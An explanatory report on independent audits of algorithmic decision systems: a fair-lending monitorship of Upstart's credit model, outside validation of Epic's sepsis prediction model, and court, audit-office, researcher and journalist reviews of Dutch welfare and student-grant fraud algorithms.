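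The monitor generated its alternatives by trying many combinations of Upstart's variables and adjusting the settings that govern training. It rejected any model that created a large new disparity for another group or significantly worsened an existing one. Two of the alternatives featured in the 2022 report:

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
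| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Better | Better still, with every group at 0.90 or above |
| Loan offers accepted | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

The error points come from Upstart's own measure, which covers both default and early repayment. The public report does not define this measure. On default alone, Model 2 was practically identical to Upstart's model. The profit estimates assume that Upstart's existing model predicts perfectly, but Relman Colfax had evidence that the model overestimated defaults.

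The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its model before the monitor finished the analysis. The monitor instead recommended that Upstart use the same method on future versions, including the same standard for deciding when an alternative was accurate enough.

### The dispute over accuracy

Upstart and the monitor never agreed on that standard. Any model's measured error varies with the borrowers used to test it. From five test samples, the monitor estimated that the average error of Upstart's model was uncertain by about 10 points in either direction, and it proposed to accept any alternative whose average error fell within that range. Upstart wanted to compare the two models directly on the same samples.

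Suppose Upstart's model has errors of 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110 on five samples, and an alternative has errors of 93, 98, 103, 108 and 113. Upstart's model averages 100, with an uncertainty of about 3.5 points. The alternative passes the monitor's test because its average of 103 is within that uncertainty, but it fails a direct comparison because its error is 3 points higher on every sample.

Upstart argued that the monitor's standard would make its models unacceptably inaccurate. Its business depends on lenders and investors who can take their money elsewhere if loans underperform. Upstart typically required an average improvement of only one point before replacing a model, which supports the claim that small differences matter to it. The monitor's range also depends on how much testing a lender does. Using 15 samples instead of five narrowed the range from about 10 points to about 5, and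 Model 2 fell only just within it. The monitor thought the 5-point range was probably too narrow, because the additional samples were not fully independent.

In the monitor's view, Upstart had accepted this uncertainty when it released its own model, so it could hardly say that an error within the range failed to meet its needs. A direct comparison can show which model is more accurate without showing that the difference matters in practice. In one experiment with a simplified model, an alternative was 8.9 points worse on loans from the training period but only 0.4 points worse on later loans. The experiment is weak evidence because data from the later period had helped to shape the alternative. The monitor's broader argument is stronger. Developers tune the existing model to score well on the chosen measure, so a fairer model will usually score slightly worse. Relman Colfax warned that even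 elaborate testing risks becoming "window-dressing" if a lender accepts no loss of accuracy.

More access would not have ended this argument, because both sides had the error figures and disagreed about how much accuracy the law requires a lender to give up. The monitor knew of no court decision on a comparable case and conceded that a judge might side with Upstart.

Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold for starting a search. It said its own approach could also reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this claim. Upstart also proposed offering lower rates to certain groups through a special-purpose credit program, which ECOA permits for disadvantaged borrowers. LDF, the SBPC and the monitor declined to collaborate on the program.

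The Student Borrower Protection Center's closing announcement, *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse* (2024), shows how findings can be reported without their qualifications. An Upstart executive quoted in it welcomed confirmation that the model "does not lead to pricing disparities" or include variables that implicate race, sex or age. The monitor had found pricing disparities, though they were below its threshold, and variables that strongly predicted age. It had also found no way to rule out hidden proxies. Its findings apply only to the versions it tested, and Upstart's *2024 Access to Credit Report* (2025) describes a model launched in December 2024, nine months after the monitorship ended.

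### How regulators treat this testing now

In 2020 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending, gave Upstart a "no-action letter", a statement that it did not intend to take enforcement action over the model. In exchange, the CFPB required Upstart to test for adverse impact and research less discriminatory alternatives. The CFPB ended the letter in June 2022 at Upstart's request, so that the company could change its models without additional review, according to Reg Report's *Bureau terminates lending firm’s ‘no action letter’ over fair lending laws* (2022).

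In its final report, the monitor urged regulators to explain how lenders should search for alternatives and how much lost accuracy they should tolerate. Federal policy has since moved the other way. In April 2025 the president ordered agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, rules and enforcement, as the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026) recounts. A year later the CFPB issued a rule stating that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability. It had received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). The rule took effect on July 21, 2026. The CFPB had already told Congress that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement and looked for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, Venable's *CFPB Makes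 Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports.

For personal loans like Upstart's, the rule removes the main federal reason to search for a less discriminatory model. It weakens the case for proxy testing less, because intentional discrimination remains illegal. The rule also restricts special-purpose credit programs, the type of remedy Upstart had proposed, as Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* explains.

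The rule interprets only ECOA, so disparate-impact law still applies elsewhere. In 2015 the Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims under a separate housing law, which covers home loans. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) also cautions that courts may not accept the CFPB's reading of ECOA. State law in California, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York still recognises disparate impact, according to Leung (2026), writing on a compliance vendor's blog. Lenders in those states therefore still have a legal reason to look for fairer models, even though the CFPB no longer checks whether they do.

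## Independent tests of a hospital sepsis model

Relman Colfax had to negotiate an agreement before it could examine Upstart's lending model. A hospital can more easily check the prediction software it buys, because it already has the software's scores and the records of what happened to each patient. University of Michigan researchers used such records to test the Epic Sepsis Model and reported in 2021 that it was far less accurate than its vendor had said. The vendor has since released a new version, which did better in a 2026 test at four health systems, though the results varied widely between them.

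### What the model does

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Prompt fluids and antibiotics reduce deaths, so hospitals want to find cases early. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released a model for this purpose in 2018. Every 15 minutes the model uses a patient's record to calculate a risk score from 0 to 100. The hospital chooses a cut-off, and staff get an alert when a score reaches it.

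The first version was a logistic regression, a formula that weights each fact about a patient and combines them into a probability. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an accuracy of 76% to 83% in its fact sheet, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. Those percentages are areas under the curve (AUC), a measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk.

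### The Michigan test

For *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the university's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. They identified sepsis from federal surveillance criteria and from diagnosis codes backed by clinical signs. Patients had sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. The researchers then checked whether the model's score had reached 6, the cut-off they used for an alert. The published totals give this table:

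| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model's sensitivity, the share of real cases it catches, was 33% (843 of 2,552). Its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, was 12% (843 of 6,971). Staff would have had to assess about eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis.

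Accuracy, the percentage of hospital stays classified correctly, would be a misleading measure because sepsis is uncommon. The model's accuracy was about 80%, but a model that never raised an alert would have scored about 93%.

Sensitivity and positive predictive value both depend on the cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more cases but raises more false alarms. The AUC summarises performance across all possible cut-offs. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Suppose two patients with sepsis score 8 and 5, and three without it score 6, 3 and 2. The model ranks five of the six possible pairs correctly, so its AUC is 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5 on average.

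At Michigan the AUC was 0.63, well below the bottom of Epic's range. The model also added little to what clinicians were already doing. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom it flagged, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics. The hospital would have had to respond to 6,971 alerts to help those 183, or about 38 for each patient.

The researchers were independent of Epic but worked at an institution that used its software, so in ISO's terms their study is closer to a second-party audit than a third-party one. Unlike New York's bias auditors, they had a clear criterion, because Epic had published a figure they could try to reproduce. They didn't need the model's formula to do this because they had its scores and the patients' records.

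### Epic's reply and the second version

Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the findings, arguing that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital needs to before switching it on. Different definitions of sepsis also explained part of the gap between Epic's results and the researchers'. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes alone. Hospitals assign these codes for payment, and they are a poor guide to when a patient became ill, so a model can predict them well and still be of little use to a nurse.

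In tests elsewhere, the first version's AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, the top of Epic's own range, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

Epic released a second version in 2022 and let each hospital fine-tune it on its own past patients. The new version is a gradient-boosted tree model, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested this version on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. They used scores the model had produced in real time and ran the old version in the background for comparison.

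The new version was better at every site and every cut-off. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 from its own tests, so this time outside researchers broadly confirmed the vendor's figure. To compare sites, the researchers set the cut-off at each one so that the model caught 60% of cases:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
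|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case arising within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The last row matters because the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis within their first hour without a blood count. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from that hour if no blood count is available yet, because they are too erratic. The model could give no reliable warning for these patients, so at Michigan it caught 60% of the remaining 70% of cases, or about 42% of all cases.

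The team also compared the model's performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no major differences beyond those that followed from each group's rate of sepsis. However, the study counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and given antibiotics. If clinicians overlooked sepsis more often in one group, the comparison could not reveal it because those cases would be missing from the data.

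The study did not measure whether the model saves lives. All four hospital systems had fine-tuned it, so the results do not apply to hospitals that use it as delivered. Many hospitals have not adopted the second version, which the study tested. Epic told the researchers that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using it in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

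### How timing can flatter a model

A prediction is useful only if it comes before the staff suspect the problem. Suppose a doctor examines a feverish patient at 2 p.m. and orders antibiotics. The model treats the order as a sign of infection, so its score jumps at 2:15. The patient meets the formal definition of sepsis at 6 p.m. A researcher who compares only the 2:15 score with the 6 p.m. diagnosis will credit the model with almost four hours' warning, although the doctor's order caused the score to rise. The first version of Epic's model did use antibiotics as an input.

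One remedy is to ignore every score that comes after clinicians first show signs of suspecting sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues moved the cutoff earlier, to the first order for antibiotics, a body-fluid culture or a lactate test, which doctors use to look for sepsis. The second version's AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03, to between 0.80 and 0.90. When it caught a case, it typically did so 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the clinicians acted, depending on the site. The first version did not maintain its performance under the same test.

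A model can also look better when researchers count whole hospital stays instead of individual scores. A model that produces a score every 15 minutes has hundreds of chances during a long stay, and a single high score at any time before sepsis begins counts as a success, even if it came several days early. A nurse who gets an alert needs to know whether the patient is about to become ill. When researchers judged each score by whether sepsis began within four hours, the model's AUC at Michigan was 0.75 rather than 0.82, and staff would have received 69 alerts for each case of sepsis. Hospitals can suppress repeat alerts for a patient for eight hours, which reduces the total considerably but does not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

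A live model can also influence the data used to judge it. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the definition of sepsis. The model would then appear to have predicted a case that its own alert had helped to create. The 2026 researchers found that sepsis rates had not changed after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind unlikely. They would have preferred to test both versions without showing alerts to staff, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

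### Why one hospital's result may not hold in another

The first reason is that the share of alerts that are correct depends on how common sepsis is among a hospital's patients. Suppose a model catches 60% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients. In a hospital where 100 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, it raises 60 correct alerts and 90 false ones, so 40% of the alerts are correct. In a hospital where only 20 of 1,000 have sepsis, the same model raises 12 correct alerts and 98 false ones, so only 11% are correct, and staff will learn to ignore them.

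The share of patients without sepsis who are wrongly flagged also changes in practice. A study of the first version in nine networked hospitals found that it did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Very sick patients often have a fast pulse and abnormal blood tests for other reasons, so they resemble patients with sepsis. This may explain why Michigan, a referral centre for complicated cases, had the lowest positive predictive value in 2026 despite having more sepsis than Emory or MetroHealth. The second version also seemed better at detecting infections patients had on arrival than those they caught in hospital, which tend to be harder to recognise.

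Local routines also affect the model's usefulness, since a hospital that is slow to run blood counts will get fewer usable scores in the first hour. Cut-offs differ so much between hospitals that copying one could be dangerous. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off of 37 instead of 14, it would have missed even more than the 40% of cases it already missed.

For these reasons the researchers advise every hospital to validate the model locally. The hospital runs the model on its own patients, ideally without showing staff the scores. It then compares the scores with patient outcomes, counting only scores produced before clinicians first suspected sepsis, and chooses a cut-off that produces a manageable number of alerts for its staff. It should repeat the validation whenever the vendor updates the model or the mix of patients changes.

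Many hospitals skip local validation, although Epic now endorses it. A spokesperson told the reporter Anuja Vaidya in 2026 that local validation and customisation are consistent with the guidance Epic gives customers. That answers the complaint that Epic oversold a universal model, but it leaves the testing to each hospital, including those with no data scientists.

### Who checks clinical AI in the United States

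The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. In 2016 Congress excluded decision-support software from the definition of a device if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. It must also work with medical information, support a health professional's decisions, and allow that professional to independently review the basis for its recommendations.

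A sepsis alert fits the last criterion poorly because a nurse cannot easily trace how a large set of decision trees produced a score. Software for time-critical decisions can also fall under FDA oversight, according to JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*. Yet many tools built into health records remain outside device review.

In January 2026, FDA revised its guidance on which clinical decision support software counts as a medical device. The National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that FDA does not intend to apply the usual device requirements to some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment, though such software may still legally be a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that most existing policies survive and that the revision is not a fundamental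 deregulatory shift. EU law, by contrast, requires an outside assessor to review many medical devices.

A second federal office, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies health-record software. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals use certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Since January 2025, developers of certified software that offers a predictive tool have had to give users 31 pieces of information about it, known as source attributes. These attributes include who paid for the tool, what data it learned from, how the developer validated it and how well it performs. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

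ONC proposed in December 2025 to abolish these requirements and adopted the change in October 2026. It takes effect on December 28, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's audit office. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay critical of the change, reports ONC's reasoning that clinicians rarely opened the information during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that safety was a matter for FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. ONC expects savings of $1.55 billion from the whole rule, which also removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria.

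Most commenters on the proposal opposed removing the information. Some argued that its main readers had always been the hospital staff who choose software and monitor its safety, not bedside clinicians, which is a good answer to ONC's first reason. But the information was no substitute for a test. Epic's first model came with a fact sheet, and the accuracy figure on it did not hold at Michigan. Disclosure was useful there because it gave researchers a specific claim to check. Hospitals can still demand the same details in their contracts, though small hospitals have less power than large ones to insist on them.

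They can also keep records of how often staff overrule the software. Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas the software approved 62% of requests, and after human review the figure was 84%, so reviewers reversed more than half of the software's non-approvals. These figures are public because Medicare kept the records and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained them through a lawsuit.

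### Assurance laboratories and the Joint Commission's guidance

Writing in the medical journal *JAMA* in December 2023, a group of researchers and federal health officials proposed a different solution, a national network of assurance laboratories. The laboratories would test models on records from varied hospitals, report results for different groups of patients, and help hospitals monitor models after adopting them. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include hospitals, universities and technology companies, began work on standards for such laboratories.

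Critics say that the laboratories would duplicate FDA's work and favour large firms. Big technology companies belong to CHAI and could help write the tests that their smaller competitors must pass, and they can more easily afford the fees. Some of the most likely hosts for the laboratories are large academic hospitals that develop AI themselves. Republican members of Congress raised concerns about such conflicts of interest in 2024.

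The objection that laboratories would duplicate FDA's work is weak for software that FDA does not review, and FDA does not tell each hospital how a model performs on its own patients. The concern about large firms is more serious. Supporters reply that laboratories could follow strict conflict-of-interest rules, and that the current system also favours large organisations. A start-up without a recognised test result must persuade hospitals one at a time, and only well-staffed hospitals can check what vendors tell them. Whether laboratories would do better depends largely on who pays them and who writes their criteria.

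The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits most US hospitals, has focused on the hospitals instead. Its guidance on responsible AI use, issued with CHAI in September 2025, advises hospitals to set up internal governance, ask vendors how they tested their products, validate tools locally, monitor them in use and report safety problems confidentially. The guidance is voluntary and does not make an independent audit a condition of accreditation.

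The results for Epic's second version varied so much among only four health systems that a single laboratory certificate could not replace local validation. The 2026 study suggests a way to combine laboratory testing with local validation. Each site ran the same analysis on its own patients and shared the results but no patient data. A laboratory could supply the method and the statisticians to hospitals that have neither.

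## Audits of Dutch fraud-detection algorithms

A hospital can test a sepsis model against its own patient records, but people suspected of benefit fraud have no such records and often do not know that a computer system helped to select them. Four kinds of outsiders have examined such systems in the Netherlands since 2020: a court, the national audit office, researchers hired by the government, and journalists. The subject was already sensitive there because a discriminatory risk system had contributed to the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud (Amnesty International, *Profiled Without Protection*, 2024).

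### The court judgment against SyRI

System Risk Indication (SyRI) linked the records of Dutch public bodies to find people who might be committing welfare, tax or labour-law fraud. A group of these bodies, such as a city and the tax authority, asked the social affairs minister to run a project. A processing agency then replaced names with codes, combined the files and compared them with a risk model. The model gave points for each risk indicator, with more points for rarer ones, and flagged every case that reached a cut-off. Government analysts reviewed the flagged cases with the names restored and issued "risk reports" on those they considered worth investigating.

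The law allowed SyRI to use 17 categories of data, including debts, housing, education and health insurance. The state ran five SyRI projects, all in districts it regarded as problem areas. It had to announce each project in the Government Gazette but did not have to tell the people whose data it used. A risk report on a person could stay in a register for two years without that person's knowledge.

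Several civil-rights and privacy groups and a trade union federation sued, arguing that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A government may interfere with that right if the interference has a legal basis, serves a legitimate aim and is proportionate to it. In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), The Hague District Court accepted the aim of fighting social security fraud, which the state put at an undisputed €153 million, and agreed that the state should use new technology to do so. It ruled against the legislation because SyRI was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable".

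The state's secrecy counted heavily against it in court. Its lawyers said that SyRI used a simple decision tree to compare existing facts and did not learn from data, but the state refused to disclose the model or its indicators because citizens could then adjust their behaviour. The judges therefore could not check this description or the assurance that inspectors had validated the model. They saw a risk that SyRI would link people to fraud because of low social status or an immigrant background, and could not assess whether the safeguards removed that risk. They also found it hard to see how people named in a risk report could defend themselves.

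The judges wrote that the law had to provide either insight into the SyRI model or other safeguards to make up for the lack of it. An independent review before each project could have been one such safeguard, but the law did not require one. The committee that advised the minister consisted of the bodies that wanted to catch fraud, and the minister could ignore its advice. The judges did not require the state to publish everything, and they did not find that SyRI discriminated, since they never saw the model.

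The claimants, who won without seeing the system, had also asked for the risk models from two projects. The court refused, saying they could seek disclosure through a separate administrative procedure.

### The Court of Audit's nine algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit, the national audit office, checks how the Dutch government spends money and carries out policy. Public audit institutions can examine government systems from the inside but had few guidelines for judging algorithms, according to *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, an article in a journal for such institutions. The Dutch office wrote its own framework and presented it in *Understanding algorithms* (2021). The framework covers governance, the model and its data, privacy, and IT controls such as access rights, with ethical questions included in each area.

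The office then applied the framework to nine algorithms in use. It chose them for their effect on citizens, their risk and their spread across policy areas, so the results do not measure how common failures are across government. Some of the algorithms were simple, such as one that matches traffic fines to addresses. Others partly automated decisions on housing benefit, pandemic aid to businesses or fitness to drive.

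The Netherlands Court of Audit found in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) that three of the nine algorithms met all the basic requirements. The most common failure had little to do with AI: six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The national identity-data office and the migration directorate had hired outside suppliers without agreeing who was responsible for what. The identity-data office could not independently verify that its algorithm judged passport photographs correctly, which could lead to discrimination. The police did not check for bias in a system that forecasts where and when crime is likely.

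These findings mostly concern missing controls. The police could not rule out bias in their forecasts, but the audit did not establish that the forecasts were biased. Checking for controls lets auditors use one set of criteria for nine very different systems. The auditors also pointed out a risk of switching an algorithm off. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one to assess applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

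The minister responsible for digital government promised to work with the organisations on the shortcomings. In October 2024 the audit office reported finding 433 AI systems across the national government, of which 120 were in regular use and 167 were experimental. About half had not had a proper risk assessment, and only 5% appeared in the public register of algorithms, according to DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). A count of AI systems may miss simple scoring rules, which can do as much damage.

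### How the student-grant agency chose whom to visit

The Dutch agency for student finance, DUO, used such rules from 2012 to 2023. Students who live away from their parents get a larger grant, and DUO wanted to find those who falsely claimed to have moved out. It gave every recipient a risk score between 0 and 180 based on type of education, age, and distance from the parents' address. Vocational students, younger students and those living near their parents scored higher.

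DUO caseworkers then went through each region's list, starting with the highest scores, and used written instructions to decide whom to check. Inspectors made unannounced home visits or questioned neighbours. If DUO concluded that a student really lived at home, it reclaimed the extra money and could impose a fine.

In June 2023 Dutch journalists reported on a survey of lawyers who had represented accused students. DutchNews' *Student finance group Duo did discriminate in fraud probes* (2024) puts the number of lawyers at 32. Of their 376 clients, 367 had a migration background, meaning they or a parent were born abroad. Students who hire lawyers are not a representative sample, so the figure could not show how DUO selected people. The education minister nevertheless suspended the risk scoring in response and ordered an outside investigation. In October 2021 DUO had asked the government's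 internal audit service to examine privacy in the process, but that work began a year later and ended only after the news broke.

### What the two commissioned investigations found

The ministry hired the consultancy PwC, and DUO hired Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit foundation. PwC's *Onderzoek misbruik uitwonendenbeurs* (2024) ("Investigation of misuse of the out-of-home grant") draws on 52 interviews and about 3,500 documents. Two former ministry officials refused to take part. PwC stated that its accountants had not produced the report and that it had assumed, without checking, that the information it received was correct and complete. The report was therefore independent research but provided no assurance in the accounting sense.

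PwC found that the designers had based the scoring rules on practical experience, without a risk analysis, and that no internal or external expert had formally validated them. A handful of employees selected students, judged the evidence and decided whether to withdraw grants, with little internal control. Nobody could reproduce their selections afterwards.

DUO did not record students' origins, so PwC compared neighbourhoods with many and few residents with a migration background. PwC used the American four-fifths rule because it knew of no equivalent European threshold. Being selected is a disadvantage here, so PwC divided the majority's selection rate by the minority's. If DUO picks 2% of one group and 4% of the other, the ratio is 0.5, well below the rule's threshold of 0.8. The method's weakness is that a student's background may differ from that of their neighbours.

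Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* ("Preventing bias", 2024) tested whether the three criteria predicted misuse. DUO had checked random samples of 387 students in 2014 and 293 in 2017. The samples supported using distance, at least for some distance bands, but gave too little support for using age or type of education. The researchers also found that caseworkers chose students living within two kilometres of their parents far more often than the risk scores would suggest. The instructions probably told caseworkers to look for such students, so DUO counted the short distance against them twice.

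Algorithm Audit still could not measure discrimination by origin. That required Statistics Netherlands, which holds data on where people and their parents were born. In May 2024 the statistics office supplied totals for more than 300,000 students, with no group small enough to identify anyone. This allowed the foundation to follow students with a non-European migration background through each step, in Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024):

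| Step in the 2014 process | Rate for students with a non-European background, compared with students of Dutch origin |
|---|---|
| Risk profile labelled the student high risk | 2.0 times as high |
| Caseworker chose the student for a home visit | 6.2 times as high |
| DUO visited but found no misuse | 3.0 times as high |

By PwC's method, the difference in home visits would be a ratio of 1 ÷ 6.2, or 0.16.

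Most of the disparity arose after the algorithm had scored students, when caseworkers chose among those labelled high risk. They were 5.5 times as likely to choose students with a non-European background. An auditor who tested only the scoring rules would have missed this. The foundation found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced and suggested that the cause may have been their instructions, which, for example, exempted student houses from visits and directed attention to students registered with relatives. The research did not cover how the bias arose at this stage.

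DUO might have defended itself by showing that one group misused the grant more often, but its own records cannot establish this. If 4% of students in each of two groups break the rules, and DUO visits 250 students in the first group and 25 in the second, it will find about ten cases in the first and one in the second. The first group will then look ten times worse in DUO's files. Algorithm Audit calls this a magnifying-glass effect.

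The last row of the table suggests that visits to students with a non-European background more often ended in a finding of misuse. This could reflect a real difference, or inspectors may have judged similar evidence differently. Algorithm Audit could not investigate the visits, and the random samples contained only about 25 cases of misuse in total, too few to compare the groups.

### Looking for bias without data on origin

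Few auditors can get help from a national statistics office. In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for Algorithm Audit, tried a method that needs no data on origin. Their software starts with all students in one group and repeatedly splits the group with the most variation in the outcome, here a high-risk label. It sets aside part of the data to test whether the most affected group differs from the rest by more than chance, and corrects for the number of comparisons.

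The group with the most high-risk labels contained more vocational students, more students living near their parents, and more people aged 15 to 18 or 25 to 50. Official statistics confirmed that, when students were grouped by origin, the worst-affected groups fit this pattern.

This success is weaker than it sounds, because the software sorted students by education, age and distance, the same facts that DUO's rules used to assign the labels. It was therefore likely to find the students whom the rules were written to single out. Only the data from Statistics Netherlands could show that these students disproportionately had a non-European background. Holstege and colleagues accept this limit and describe the method as a starting point for human experts.

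### Apology, refunds and damages

The government apologised in March 2024 for indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact in American law. In October a district court overturned one of DUO's decisions because a discriminatory profile had led to the check. The legal news service DataGuidance reported that the Dutch data protection authority then found that DUO had broken EU data protection law by treating students differently without an objective justification. Amnesty International welcomed the response but objected that no official body had fully tested each criterion against discrimination law. It argued that DUO had also discriminated by social class, because the profile automatically gave vocational students higher scores.

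In November 2024 the government decided to reverse every penalty and repayment order that resulted from the risk-based checks, as part of a €61 million plan. The first refunds followed in September 2025. According to DUO's *Stand van de uitvoering OCW 2026*, the agency first had to analyse about 10,000 files, and some of the former students involved were behind on their debts to it.

The minister accepted in April 2026 that the state was also liable for damages. The Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026), a letter to parliament, gives the terms. The state will offer €500 each to about 12,000 people who had a home visit but no penalty. It will offer €2,000 plus interest to each of about 10,000 who were penalised, who can ask for an individual assessment instead. The ministry expects this to cost €80 million, roughly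 half of it for administration, and to take until 2030. Some of the money will go to students who did cheat, because the state obtained the evidence against them unlawfully too.

DUO has used random checks since 2023 while it develops a new method. Random selection treats groups equally but finds misuse less often. In 2014 the old process found misuse in 38.9% of its checks, against 3.6% in that year's random sample. DUO would need about eleven times as many random checks to find the same number of cases, and nearly all of those checks would involve honest students. A state commission nevertheless advised the government in June 2026 to stop using data-driven profiling in public services, according to Cursor's *State Commission*, a university news report.

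### How journalists tested Rotterdam's welfare model

Rotterdam used a machine-learning model from 2017 to 2021 to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients for investigation. The consultancy Accenture built the first version. In 2021 the city's audit office warned that the model might be using gender and residential area to determine risk, according to the magazine Compact. A member of the national parliament asked about such systems, but the interior minister declined to order a national investigation, partly because this was a matter for the municipalities.

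Journalists at Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, went further than either. They asked public bodies across Europe for their fraud-detection models under freedom-of-information laws. Rotterdam gave them the source code, the list of inputs and internal evaluations, and released the trained model when they raised the prospect of legal action. Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED published the results in March 2023 as *Inside the Suspicion Machine*.

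The reporters had white-box access, which Relman Colfax did not get in full from Upstart and the judges in the SyRI case did not get at all. The model had 315 inputs, including caseworkers' subjective impressions of a person, and combined hundreds of decision trees into a score between 0 and 1. The reporters could run it on invented people, changing one fact at a time to see how the score changed. Being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch raised the score.

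An experiment of this kind shows what the model does with a given set of facts, but not how many people the city wrongly investigated, since that also depends on who was on welfare and how investigators used the ranking. Rotterdam had stopped using the model before the story appeared, so the findings came too late to help the people it had ranked.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam set out to avoid these mistakes with Smart Check, a model meant to identify welfare applications that needed a closer look before approval. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw described the model's history, with the city's cooperation, in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025).

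The developers used 15 inputs and left out nationality, gender and age. They chose a type of model that shows how much each input adds to a score, and trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. The city consulted outside experts and a council of welfare recipients and their advocates. The council opposed the project, arguing that the city should not treat applicants as suspects.

The first version wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones, even though it had no data on their nationality. To correct this, the developers reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted for more than others. On the old data, the difference between the groups largely disappeared.

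The city then tested the model on nearly 1,600 real applications over three months in 2023. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch applicants and women more often. It also flagged more applications than caseworkers did but was no better at finding the ones that deserved investigation. Amsterdam abandoned it later that year, after spending about €500,000.

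The reversal can happen because a model's error rates depend on the people it scores. Suppose a model wrongly flags 20% of honest applicants with irregular bank deposits and 5% of other honest applicants. In the old files, a third of the honest applicants in each of two groups had irregular deposits, so the model wrongly flagged 10% of honest applicants in both groups and looked fair. Among new honest applicants, the share with irregular deposits rises to two thirds in the first group and stays at a third in the second. The same model now wrongly flags 15% of honest applicants in the first group and 10% in the second.

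Such a shift was likely because Amsterdam's old files covered people whom officials had already chosen to investigate, while the pilot covered ordinary applicants. Correcting for nationality also does not guarantee equal treatment of men and women, because the new weights affect every prediction. The pilot was small enough that chance could explain some of the differences too. Amsterdam still had a clear reason to stop, since the model was no better than the caseworkers it was supposed to improve on.

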